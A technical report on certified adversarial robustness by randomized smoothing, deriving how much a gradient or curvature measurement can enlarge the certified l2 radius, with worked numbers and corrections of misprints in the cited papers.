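# Gradient and curvature information in randomized smoothing certificates

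## Randomized smoothing and the standard certificate

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. A short formula then uses only that label's share of the results to compute a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Since 2020, researchers have asked how much more they could prove by also using the gradient of this share, meaning how fast and in which direction the share changes as the input moves.

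Certification is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip a classifier's label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes a recurring pattern in which a defence holds against known attacks and then fails against stronger or better-tuned ones. Certification instead computes, for a given input, a radius within which no attack can change the label. The radius guarantees only that the label is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong at an input can still receive a large radius there. Exact verification of common neural networks is NP-complete, which rules it out for networks of practical size. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box, but it requires many evaluations per input and its guarantee holds only with high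 probability.

### The procedure

Take a classifier that maps an input x, say an image made of d numbers, to a label. This is the base classifier, and smoothing needs nothing from it except the label. Pick the class to certify, and write f = 1 wherever the base classifier returns that class and f = 0 elsewhere. Now add Gaussian noise ε to the input, independently in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to x + ε. The top-class probability p is the probability, over the noise, that the base classifier returns this winning class:

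p(x) = P(f(x + ε) = 1), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Distances here are l2 distances, meaning the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel of an image by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of about 97 for σ = 0.25 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

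Earlier papers had already proved smaller radii for the same construction. Cohen and colleagues proved the one now in standard use, and since nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, they paired it with a sampling procedure:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify N fresh noisy copies (N = 100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
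3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution and exceeds the true p with probability at most α (0.001).
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the candidate with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

The count uses fresh copies because the sample used to choose a class for its many votes tends to overstate that class's probability. If the first hundred copies lead to the wrong choice of class, the bound will usually be below 0.5 and the procedure abstains.

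Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate wins 80,000 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound is about 0.796, Φ⁻¹(0.796) is about 0.83, and the certified radius is about 0.41. Exact knowledge that p = 0.8 would give 0.42, so estimating p from samples barely reduces the radius. With 50,300 votes the candidate still has a majority, but the lower bound is about 0.498, so the procedure abstains.

Finite sampling reduces the certified radius much more when the top class's probability is close to 1. If all N votes agree, the bound is α^(1/N), which is 0.99993 for these settings, and the radius is about 3.8σ however robust the classifier really is. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show this limit. They report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 49% for radius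 0.5 and zero for radius 1, since 3.8 × 0.25 is just under 1. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify, and ordinary accuracy falls from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

The procedure is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues certified a subsample of 500. *RRISE* (2026) still starts from the same one-sided bound and radius, and estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

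One way to get larger radii is to train a base classifier that handles noise better and so has a higher p. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, did this with adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs chosen to fool the current model. They raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% without changing the certificate. Methods that use gradient and curvature information instead improve the proof and leave the classifier unchanged.

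### The top class against the rest

The theorem behind the procedure is slightly more general than the procedure. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the label cannot change within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the expression to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This treats all other classes as one and requires the top class to keep more than half of the probability, which guarantees that it remains the most likely class. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that this simplification can only shrink the radius, because p_B never exceeds 1 − p_A.

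The loss can be large in theory. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the two-class formula gives 0.55σ and the simplified one gives 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because, in their experience, most of the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up. The 2020 papers on gradient information keep the simplification, so any gain they get from the gradient is relative to σΦ⁻¹(p), not to the two-class formula.

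### Why the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)

The radius comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose we know only p at x, and let δ be a perturbation of length r. Of all the base classifiers with this p, the worst case is the one with the smallest probability of f = 1 at x + δ. If that probability is still above 1/2, the real classifier also keeps its majority at x + δ.

Every candidate has to place f = 1 on a region that holds a fraction p of the noise around x. The aim is to choose the region so that it holds as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. What matters at a point z is therefore the ratio of the two noise densities, that of the noise around x + δ divided by that of the noise around x:

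exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − r²) / (2σ²)).

The ratio depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The cheapest points for f = 1 are thus the ones farthest back from δ. Fill them in order until they hold a fraction p of the noise around x, and the result is a half-space: f = 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and f = 0 beyond it. (Statisticians will recognise the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which finds the most powerful test between two distributions by thresholding the same ratio.)

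The rest is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ the noise around x is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary sits at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre of the noise by r toward the boundary leaves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

as the probability of f = 1. This exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is simply the distance from x to the flat boundary of the worst-case half-space, which for p = 0.8 is 0.84σ. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, reach the same bound by averaging f over every coordinate except the one along δ. Their proof makes it plain why the dimension d does not appear in the formula.

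Salman and colleagues put the result in another form, as a limit on how fast p can change. For any base classifier at all, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz: between two inputs at distance r it changes by at most r/σ. To prove this they bound the gradient of p. Among all f with a given p, the slope of p in any direction is largest for a half-space facing that direction, and this gives

σ‖∇p‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

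where φ is the standard normal density. The left-hand side is the scaled gradient norm. Since the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) equals ∇p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the inequality caps its length at 1/σ, which is the Lipschitz claim. The label of x is safe until Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero, and at the steepest permitted rate that takes a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p).

Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of p itself by a constant, without transforming it by Φ⁻¹. The radius from that bound never exceeds about 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote, whereas the radius from the transformed version goes to infinity as p approaches 1.

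### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight, and distinguish two meanings of the word. One is that no perturbation longer than the certified radius can be certified from p alone. For every such perturbation, there is a base classifier with the measured probabilities whose smoothed label changes there, namely a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. The certified region, the set of perturbations for which the label provably stays the same, is therefore exactly a ball when p is the only measurement.

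The other meaning concerns particular classifiers. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, it can be arbitrarily far below the true radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which f = 0 on a short interval centred on the input and f = 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, p at the centre is 0.54, and the certified radius is 0.1. But p is lowest at the centre, where noise is most likely to land in the interval, so the smoothed label never changes and the true radius is infinite.

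It is harder to determine how much larger the certified radius could be for real networks. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at points with certified radius R and found a label change within 1.5R for 17% of them and within 2R for 53%. No method could have doubled the certified radius for about half of the images. The failed attacks are weaker evidence that a larger radius is possible, because the search may have missed a perturbation that changes the label.

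### What p leaves out

Two base classifiers in the plane show what the vote share hides. Both have p = 0.8 at x.

The half-space classifier has f = 0 beyond a straight line 0.84σ to the right of x. All of its errors are on that side, and moving the input 0.84σ to the right flips the vote. The disc classifier has f = 1 inside a disc of radius 1.79σ centred on x and f = 0 outside. Its errors surround x, so a step in any direction brings the input closer to some errors and further from others, and the vote flips only after about 1.46σ. Both classifiers still receive the same certified radius, 0.84σ, because any two functions with equal p at an input have the same worst-case bound, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states in general form.

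The gradient of p distinguishes the two classifiers. Its scaled norm is 0.28 for the half-space classifier, the largest value possible at p = 0.8, and zero for the disc classifier, by symmetry. A zero gradient therefore excludes the half-space, which fixed the certified radius at 0.84σ. It does not by itself prove the full radius of 1.46σ, because errors concentrated in two opposite regions can also make contributions to the gradient that cancel, and these errors can lie closer to the input.

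A gradient sounds like something that the black-box setting cannot supply. The base classifier returns only labels, and a label jumps from one value to another with no slope in between. The smoothed probability has no such jumps. Write p as an integral of f(z) against the noise density centred on x. Moving x moves only the density, so the derivative falls on the density and never on f, and the gradient of a Gaussian density with respect to its centre is the density times (z − x)/σ². With z = x + ε this gives

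∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

Salman and colleagues derive the identity from Stein's lemma, a standard result on Gaussian averages, and note that it holds for classifiers that return only labels. To estimate the gradient in practice, one keeps the noise vectors for which the classifier returns the top class, replaces the others with zero, averages over all N and divides by σ². With the half-space classifier, the vectors that are kept tend to point away from the errors, so their average has a clear direction, whereas with the disc classifier they cancel out.

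This requires no extra runs of the network, because the votes used to estimate p already contain the information. But the average is noisy, especially in high dimension. Salman and colleagues used this estimate to build an attack, but the attack was weak, and they suspected that the estimate's variance was too high.

### Two sets of names

Two papers from October 2020 independently showed what can be proved from p and its gradient together, but they use "first-order" for different certificates. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, number a certificate by the highest derivative of p that it uses. The standard certificate uses only the value of p, so it is "zeroth-order", and the one that adds the gradient is "first-order". Levine and colleagues number a certificate by the derivative that its theorem bounds. They call the standard certificate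 "first-order" because it rests on a Lipschitz bound, which limits slope, and the certificate with the gradient "second-order" because it rests on a limit on curvature.

In a footnote, Levine and colleagues describe the certificate of Mohapatra and colleagues as identical to their own, which is correct for the l2 radius. To avoid confusion over numbering, this report names the certificates by their inputs. The *value-only certificate* is the standard one, σΦ⁻¹(p), computed from p alone. The *gradient certificate* is computed from p and ∇p, whatever order number a paper gives it.

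## What the exact gradient adds to the l2 radius

If p and its gradient were known exactly, rather than estimated by sampling, the gradient certificate would give an l2 radius at least as large as the value-only radius σΦ⁻¹(p), and strictly larger unless the base classifier is a half-space. But even with the most favourable gradient, which is zero, the radius is smaller than the value-only certificate would give for a classifier with half as many errors under noise.

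### The theorem

Write m for the scaled gradient norm, σ‖∇p(x)‖. Levine and colleagues prove that for every base classifier and every perturbation δ of length r,

p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(w − r/σ) − Φ(u − r/σ),

where the numbers u < w solve

Φ(w) − Φ(u) = p,
φ(w) − φ(u) = m.

The certified radius is the r at which the right-hand side of the inequality falls to one half. A corollary in Mohapatra and colleagues has the same equations in different notation.

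In the worst case, x lies between two parallel planes, with f = 1 between them and f = 0 outside. The near plane is wσ ahead of x in the direction of the perturbation, and the far plane is |u|σ behind x. When m takes its largest possible value, φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the far plane moves to infinity, w equals Φ⁻¹(p), and the formula reduces to the value-only bound.

Computing the radius takes two one-dimensional searches, neither of which requires running the network again. Let a = Φ(u), the probability that the noise lands behind the far plane. The first equation then gives w = Φ⁻¹(a + p). As a rises from 0 to (1 − p)/2, the difference φ(w) − φ(u) continuously decreases from its maximum to zero, so exactly one a matches the given m. The first search finds this a, and the second finds r.

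### Deriving the slab

The derivation starts like that of the value-only certificate, by averaging f over every coordinate except the one along δ. Let t be the displacement from x along δ in units of σ, and let g(t) be the average of f over the noise at that displacement. The problem then reduces to three integrals:

p(x) = ∫ g(t) φ(t) dt,
σ × (slope of p along δ) = ∫ t g(t) φ(t) dt,
p(x + δ) = ∫ g(t) L(t) φ(t) dt, with L(t) = exp(rt/σ − r²/(2σ²)).

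The second line is the component along δ of the earlier identity for ∇p, and L is again the ratio of the two noise densities. If δ points directly against the gradient, the second integral equals −m. The task is to choose g, with values between 0 and 1, to minimize the third integral while holding the first two at their measured values.

With only the first constraint, the ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma solves the problem: set g = 1 wherever L is below some constant. A second constraint calls for the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Mohapatra and colleagues take from a 1952 paper by Chernoff and Scheffé. The constant becomes a straight line. Suppose that for some k₀ and k₁ the function

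g*(t) = 1 where L(t) < k₀ + k₁t, and 0 where L(t) > k₀ + k₁t

satisfies both constraints. Then no other function that satisfies them gives a smaller p(x + δ).

For the proof, let g be any other candidate. The difference g − g* is at most zero where L is below the line, because g* is 1 there, and at least zero where L is above the line, because g* is 0 there. The product (g − g*)(L − k₀ − k₁t) is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral against φ. Since g and g* have the same first and second integrals, the terms with k₀ and k₁ cancel, so ∫ g L φ is at least ∫ g* L φ.

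The line we need crosses L at two points, u and w, chosen to satisfy the two constraints. Because L is an exponential curve, and therefore convex, the line lies above the curve between u and w and below it everywhere else. The lemma then gives g* = 1 between u and w and g* = 0 outside. In the full input space, the region where g* = 1 is a slab, bounded by two parallel planes perpendicular to the gradient. Levine and colleagues derive the slab with Lagrange multipliers, using the fact that a line and an exponential curve cross at most twice.

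For a slab, the first integral is Φ(w) − Φ(u) and the second is φ(u) − φ(w). Setting them equal to p and −m gives the equations of the theorem. Moving the centre of the noise forward by r subtracts r/σ from both boundaries, which gives the bound on p(x + δ).

The argument so far assumes that δ points directly against the gradient. In any other direction p falls less steeply at first, so the slope along δ is greater than −m. The slab that matches this slope lies further forward, with its near plane further from x, and the bound on p(x + δ) is higher. The bound is therefore lowest directly against the gradient, and that direction determines the l2 radius, so the formula contains only the gradient's norm. The gradient's direction matters for certified regions that are not balls.

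### Misprints in the two papers

An implementation of the certificate that follows the published formulas will contain a sign error. In the notation used here, Mohapatra and colleagues print the second equation (their 7b) as φ(u) − φ(w) = m, but it should be φ(w) − φ(u) = m. Their proof states the constraint correctly, with −m on the right-hand side, but drops the minus sign in the next step. The NeurIPS version of their paper has the same error.

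The printed equation can overstate the certified radius. For p = 0.8, σ = 1 and a gradient half the maximum size, it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.01. The larger value is the safe distance in the direction of the gradient, where p initially rises, so it is not a valid radius for perturbations in all directions. The equation also conflicts with the paper's own correct statement that a linear classifier receives the same l2 radius as under the value-only certificate.

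The appendix of Levine and colleagues prints the density ratio as exp(t − r²/(2σ²)), without the factor r/σ in front of t. The ratio should average to 1 over the noise around x, because both densities integrate to 1, but the printed expression does so only when r = σ. The theorem still holds because the proof uses the ratio only to establish the shape of the worst case, which is a slab with either expression, and computes the final bound from the shifted density itself.

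Their main text also has "lower bound" once where it needs "upper bound". The radius shrinks as the gradient norm grows, so a certificate that uses an estimated norm is safe only if the estimate is unlikely to be too small.

### The radii for p = 0.8

When p = 0.8 and σ = 1, the scaled gradient norm can be anything from 0 to φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8)) = φ(0.842) = 0.280.

At m = 0.280, the worst case is the half-space with its boundary at 0.842, and the certified radius is 0.84. Mohapatra and colleagues show that at the largest gradient, the half-space is the only base classifier that fits the measurements, apart from differences on sets of probability zero. Any other classifier with the same p would have to exchange some of the region f = 1 behind the boundary for an equal amount beyond it, which lowers the gradient. The true radius is therefore also 0.84, and no further information could increase the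 certified radius.

At m = 0.140, half the maximum, the equations give u = −1.682 and w = 1.021. To check:

- Φ(1.021) − Φ(−1.682) = 0.846 − 0.046 = 0.800
- φ(1.021) − φ(−1.682) = 0.237 − 0.097 = 0.140

The errors have total probability 0.2, of which 0.154 lies beyond the near plane and 0.046 beyond the far one. Solving Φ(1.021 − r) − Φ(−1.682 − r) = 0.5 gives r = 1.01, an increase of 20%.

At m = 0 the slab is symmetric, with planes at ±1.282 and a probability of 0.1 outside each. The radius is 1.27, which is 51% larger than the 0.84 at which the half-space classifier reaches a tie. At a distance of 0.84, the worst classifier with zero gradient still gives the predicted class 65% of the vote. Halving the gradient brings only 40% of the gain from removing it.

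The same calculation for other values of p gives these radii, in units of σ. The last column is the value-only radius for a classifier with half the error probability.

| p | Largest gradient (value-only radius) | Half the largest | Zero gradient | Value-only radius with half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

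In relative terms, the gradient matters most for uncertain inputs. Knowing that the gradient is zero increases the certified radius by a factor of 2.7 at p = 0.6, but only 1.11 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.51, just above the threshold, the radius grows from 0.025σ to 0.22σ. The value-only radius is smaller because it must hold even if the vote starts falling at the steepest possible rate, whereas a vote with zero gradient at first falls only with the square of the distance.

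The absolute gain is never large. It is about 0.43σ at p = 0.6, peaks at about 0.46σ near p = 0.69, and then declines, reaching about 0.43σ again at p = 0.8. For p close to 1 it is roughly σ ln 2/Φ⁻¹(p), because halving a small tail of the normal distribution moves its boundary by about that much. At p = 0.9999, a zero gradient increases the radius from 3.72σ to 3.89σ, less than 5%.

### Why a zero gradient does not help more

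The gradient can be zero even when the errors lie on only two opposite sides of the input x, because the two groups cancel. The worst-case classifier puts half of its errors ahead of x and half behind it.

A perturbation toward one group then has to contend with half of the errors instead of all of them. This gives a simple bound. The slab's vote at distance r is at most Φ(w − r/σ), which drops to one half when r reaches wσ, the distance to the near plane. The near side always holds at least half of the errors, since otherwise the gradient would point the other way, and so w cannot exceed Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2). The radius R from the gradient certificate therefore satisfies

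σΦ⁻¹(p) ≤ R < σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2).

The gradient can at most halve the error probability in the standard formula. At p = 0.8, a zero gradient gives about the same radius as raising p to 0.9.

Levine and colleagues give the same explanation and say that the radius falls slightly below this limit at p = 0.6, but the shortfall is 19% (0.68σ against 0.84σ). At this short distance, noise around the perturbed input still often lands in the errors behind it, which also reduces the vote for the correct class. At p = 0.8 the input has moved far enough that the shortfall is about 1%, and at p = 0.99 it is negligible.

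The gradient certificate can fall far short of the true radius when errors surround the input. For the disc classifier, it certifies 1.27σ of a true radius of 1.46σ. Suppose the disc is instead a ball in 150,528 dimensions, the size of a 224 by 224 colour image, again with p = 0.8 at its centre. The smoothed label then changes only after about 21σ, because in so many dimensions a step in any one direction hardly changes how far a typical noisy copy lies from the centre. The certified radius is still 1.27σ, because p and the gradient are the same as for the disc.

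### What tightness rules out

The gradient certificate, like the value-only one, is tight for the measurements it uses, so a small improvement in the radius cannot be blamed on a loose proof. For every possible pair of values of p and the gradient norm, Levine and colleagues construct a slab classifier that has those values and whose vote reaches one half exactly at the certified radius, so certifying any larger radius would be wrong for that classifier.

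Levine and colleagues therefore present their theorem as a negative result as much as a new method. No proof can certify a larger l2 radius from these two measurements. Assuming that the base classifier is a neural network does not help, because a very small network can represent a slab. Training could reduce the gradient at particular inputs, but the certified radius at those inputs still could not exceed σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2).

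The l2 bound of Cohen and colleagues is optimal among certificates computed from p alone. With the gradient added, the optimal radius at p = 0.6 can be up to 2.7 times as large. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Mohapatra and colleagues wrote that the lack of a better l2 radius was to be expected because the Cohen bound is optimal, but that optimality doesn't cover certificates that also use the gradient. If the gains on real images are small, the reason must be high values of p, gradients close to the maximum, or the computation needed to estimate the gradients.

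The negative result limits only certificates based on p and its gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues describe certification in general as taking every smoothed classifier that matches the measurements and certifying the perturbations that are safe for all of them. An additional exact measurement can only rule out classifiers, so it can never shrink the certified region. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that the derivatives of p of all orders at x together determine p everywhere, so with all of them the certified region would be exactly where p stays above one half. A certificate could therefore exclude the slab and prove more if it also used second derivatives, some other fact about where the errors lie, or an assumption about the base classifier that slabs violate.

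### Several classes

The radii so far treat all classes other than the top class as a single class. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes this simplification as standard. A certificate that compares the classes individually can give a larger radius, but the version that uses gradients needs more information than the version that uses only values.

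The value-only version needs the probabilities of only the top two classes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives an upper bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ) on the probability, at distance r from x, of a class with probability q at x. This bound increases with q, so the runner-up at x has the highest upper bound of any rival at every distance.

When the certificate uses gradients, the rival class with the highest probability may not have the highest upper bound. Levine and colleagues get a rival's upper bound by applying their theorem to 1 − f, where f now marks the rival, so the bound depends on the rival's gradient as well as its probability. A class with a small gradient may have its votes on two opposite sides of x, so a step toward one group is a step away from the other. A class with fewer votes, all on one side, can gain faster and overtake it.

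A one-dimensional example with σ = 1 shows that the error can be serious. Let x be at 0, and divide the line among three classes:

- Class A occupies the stretch from −1.66 to 0.38 and has probability 0.60.
- Class B occupies everything below −1.66 and the stretch from 0.38 to 0.88, and has probability 0.21 and zero gradient.
- Class C occupies everything above 0.88 and has probability 0.19 and the largest gradient possible for that probability.

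If the input moves to the right, A and C tie at a distance of 0.61 with about 40% of the vote each, and beyond that point C wins. Comparing the lower bound for A only with the upper bound for the runner-up, B, would give a radius of 0.78, which is wrong because it ignores the gradient of C, the third-place class.

In this example, most of the gain in radius comes from counting the rival classes separately rather than from using gradients. For class A, the value-only certificate with the usual simplification gives a radius of 0.25, and adding A's gradient raises it to 0.32. The value-only formula for the top two classes gives 0.53, and using the gradients of all three classes gives 0.61.

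Levine and colleagues mention the extension to several classes but do not pursue it, because estimating a gradient for each class may require too much computation. For a class with few votes, one can skip the gradient and use the value-only upper bound, which is equivalent to assuming the largest possible gradient. Levine and colleagues also do not claim that the multi-class extension would be tight. The bound for the top class assumes that the input moves in the direction in which that class loses votes fastest, while the bound for a rival assumes the direction in which the rival gains votes fastest. In the example, these directions coincide and a single classifier attains both bounds, but in general there may be no classifier that does.

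## Curvature bounds and higher derivatives

Levine and colleagues took the idea for their certificate from *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020), which certifies unsmoothed networks by bounding their curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient can change. If a known bound holds everywhere, the network's output and gradient at one input are enough to compute a certified radius. Gaussian smoothing provides such a bound for every base classifier.

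### Curvature certificates for ordinary networks

Let s(x) be a network's score for the predicted class minus its score for one rival class, so that the rival wins only once s falls below zero. Let G be the norm of the gradient of s at x, and suppose that the second derivative of s, at any point and in any direction, lies between −K and K. After a step of length r,

s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − Gr − Kr²/2,

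so s stays positive up to at least

r = (√(G² + 2K s(x)) − G) / K.

The certificate of Singla and Feizi also uses gradients at other points. They look for the nearest point x′ with s(x′) = 0, which is hard because s is not convex. For any η, the minimum over x′ of ½‖x′ − x‖² + η s(x′) is at most half the squared distance from x to that nearest point. When |η| ≤ 1/K, the first term curves upward at least as strongly as the second can curve downward, so the sum is convex and gradient steps find its minimum. The algorithm tries up to 30 values of η, with up to 20 gradient steps for each. If s = 0 at the final point, that point is provably the closest adversarial example. If s is still positive there, the point's distance from x is only a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example.

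All of this depends on a good value for K. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi compute K from products of weight-matrix norms, which grow quickly with depth. In a four-layer network with ordinary training, the computed K was about 15,000 times the largest curvature they measured at test images. They therefore add K to the training loss as a penalty.

Their experiments cover fully connected networks with two to four layers and smooth activation functions. The method does not apply to the ReLU activation, which has a kink, but they give a separate bound for two-layer ReLU networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a three-layer sigmoid network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0% at radius 0.5. The curvature penalty raised this to 88%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 95%, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 97%. At radius 1.58, their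 two-, three- and four-layer networks reached 70%, 58% and 53%, against about 45% for the best competing method at each depth. These certificates consider only the runner-up class by default. A guarantee against every class would require taking the smallest radius over all the other classes.

Singla and Feizi also compared their method with randomized smoothing on MNIST at radius 0.5. For sigmoid networks, their certified accuracy was higher with two layers (95.6% against 93.8%) and three layers (95.0% against 94.0%), but slightly lower with four (93.4% against 93.7%). Their guarantee is deterministic, whereas the smoothing guarantee has a small failure probability. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, their best certified accuracy was 26.5%, from a network whose ordinary accuracy was only 45%.

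### The curvature of a smoothed classifier

The base classifier jumps between labels, so only the smoothed probability p can have a curvature limit. Pick a direction, and let z be the component of the noise along it, in units of σ. Differentiating the Gaussian density twice gives

second derivative of p = E[(z² − 1) f(x + ε)] / σ².

The factor z² − 1 is positive where |z| > 1 and negative where |z| < 1, so the second derivative of p is largest when f is 1 where |z| > 1 and 0 elsewhere. Its value is then 2φ(1)/σ², or about 0.484/σ². Swapping the two regions gives the minimum, −2φ(1)/σ². The second derivative therefore lies between −0.484/σ² and 0.484/σ² for any base classifier, direction and dimension.

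An appendix theorem of Singla and Feizi already gives a limit of this kind, but with 1/σ² in place of 0.484/σ². Their proof bounds the positive and negative parts of the second derivative separately, which ignores the cancellation between them. With their limit, an input with p = 0.8 and zero gradient gets a radius of 0.77σ, less than the value-only radius of 0.84σ.

### The quadratic certificate

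With the sharper limit, the argument for ordinary networks carries over directly. Let m again be the scaled gradient norm. Then

p(x + δ) ≥ p − m r/σ − φ(1) r²/σ²,

and the right-hand side reaches one half at

r = σ (√(m² + 4φ(1)(p − ½)) − m) / (2φ(1)).

This formula needs no numerical search, but its radius is always smaller than that of the tight gradient certificate. In units of σ:

| p | Quadratic, zero gradient | Tight, zero gradient | Quadratic, largest gradient | Tight, largest gradient |
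|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 1.42 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 2.33 |

The last column is also the value-only radius, so the quadratic certificate can give a smaller radius than a certificate that ignores the gradient. At p = 0.8 it gives a larger one only if the gradient is below about 55% of its maximum. Above p ≈ 0.90 it never does, and its radius cannot exceed 1.44σ even for a unanimous vote. The constant slope bound of Salman and colleagues also limits the radius, to 0.63σ.

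One reason for the loss is that the limit of 0.484/σ² cannot be reached at most values of p. The classifier that reaches it with a negative second derivative has f = 1 where |z| < 1, so p = 0.68. At p = 0.8, the most negative second derivative possible with zero gradient is −0.45/σ², and the half-space classifier has a second derivative of −0.24/σ².

A larger loss comes from assuming that the curvature stays at its limit all the way to the tie. For the worst-case slab at p = 0.8 and zero gradient, the second derivative weakens from −0.45/σ² at x to −0.18/σ² at a distance of σ and −0.04/σ² at the tie. The parabola keeps steepening and is falling by 0.54 per σ when it reaches one half, although no smoothed probability can fall faster than φ(0), about 0.40 per σ. The tight certificate avoids this because it follows the vote of an actual classifier.

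Singla and Feizi found a similar loss in ordinary networks. For a two-layer network, replacing the global curvature bound with one that holds only near the input raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.58.

### Lipschitz functions that smoothing cannot approximate

Some researchers build robust classifiers from networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and Levine and colleagues cite one such design that can approximate every Lipschitz function. Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function, since Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz. But Levine and colleagues point out that smoothing cannot even approximate every Lipschitz function, because every smoothed function must also obey the curvature constraint that their certificate uses.

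For σ = 1, the gap can be seen with the tent-shaped function 0.84 − |t|, where t is the displacement from x along one direction. This function is 1-Lipschitz and falls to zero at a distance of 0.84 on both sides. Suppose that Φ⁻¹(p) matches the tent at its peak, so that p = 0.8 there. Since p is smooth, its initial slope is zero or positive in at least one of the two directions. On that side, the gradient certificate guarantees a vote of at least 65% at distance 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 0.39 where the tent is zero. Reducing σ allows a sharper peak, but only by raising the Lipschitz constant 1/σ.

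This restricts the values of Φ⁻¹(p), and therefore the certified radii, but it does not rule out any particular arrangement of labels under smoothing.

### Derivatives of every order

The same differentiation works for higher orders. The k-th derivative of p in a given direction is E[Hₖ(z) f(x + ε)]/σᵏ, where Hₖ is a polynomial of degree k (H₁ = z, H₂ = z² − 1, H₃ = z³ − 3z, and so on). The root-mean-square size of Hₖ under the normal distribution is √(k!), so the k-th derivative is at most √(k!)/σᵏ. A Taylor series divides the k-th derivative by k!, which makes the k-th term at distance r at most

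(r/σ)ᵏ / √(k!).

These terms shrink fast enough for the series to converge at every distance. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this in d dimensions with a ratio test. Their Theorem 2 states that every Gaussian-smoothed function is analytic and that its Taylor series converges to it everywhere, so exact derivatives of all orders at x determine p uniquely.

Mohapatra and colleagues also argue that the results of three 2020 papers, by Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues, cannot extend to certificates that use higher derivatives, because the certified region is exact when all derivatives are used. By their account, the three papers prove that smoothing cannot combine high accuracy with large certified radii in norms that limit the largest coordinate change more than the total. In input dimension d, the certified radius shrinks like 1/√d for the l∞ norm, which is the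 largest change to any coordinate, but not for the l2 norm.

Mohapatra and colleagues are correct that a theorem about value-only certificates does not limit other certificates. But it does not follow, as they claim, that an exact region implies large radii in every norm. If the base classifier is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), the true l∞ radius is the l2 radius divided by √d. More information, such as higher derivatives, can close the gap between the certified region and the true one, but it cannot increase the true radius.

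Nor does Theorem 2 conflict with the small gain from the gradient alone, because it gives no indication of how much each order contributes.

### What an exact Hessian would add

The next measurement after the gradient is the Hessian, the d by d matrix of second derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues set up the certification problem for derivatives of any order, but their certificate, which they call a proof of concept, stops at the gradient. Their version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the form of the worst case. With the gradient, f = 1 where the density ratio L lies below a linear function, and adding the Hessian makes that function quadratic.

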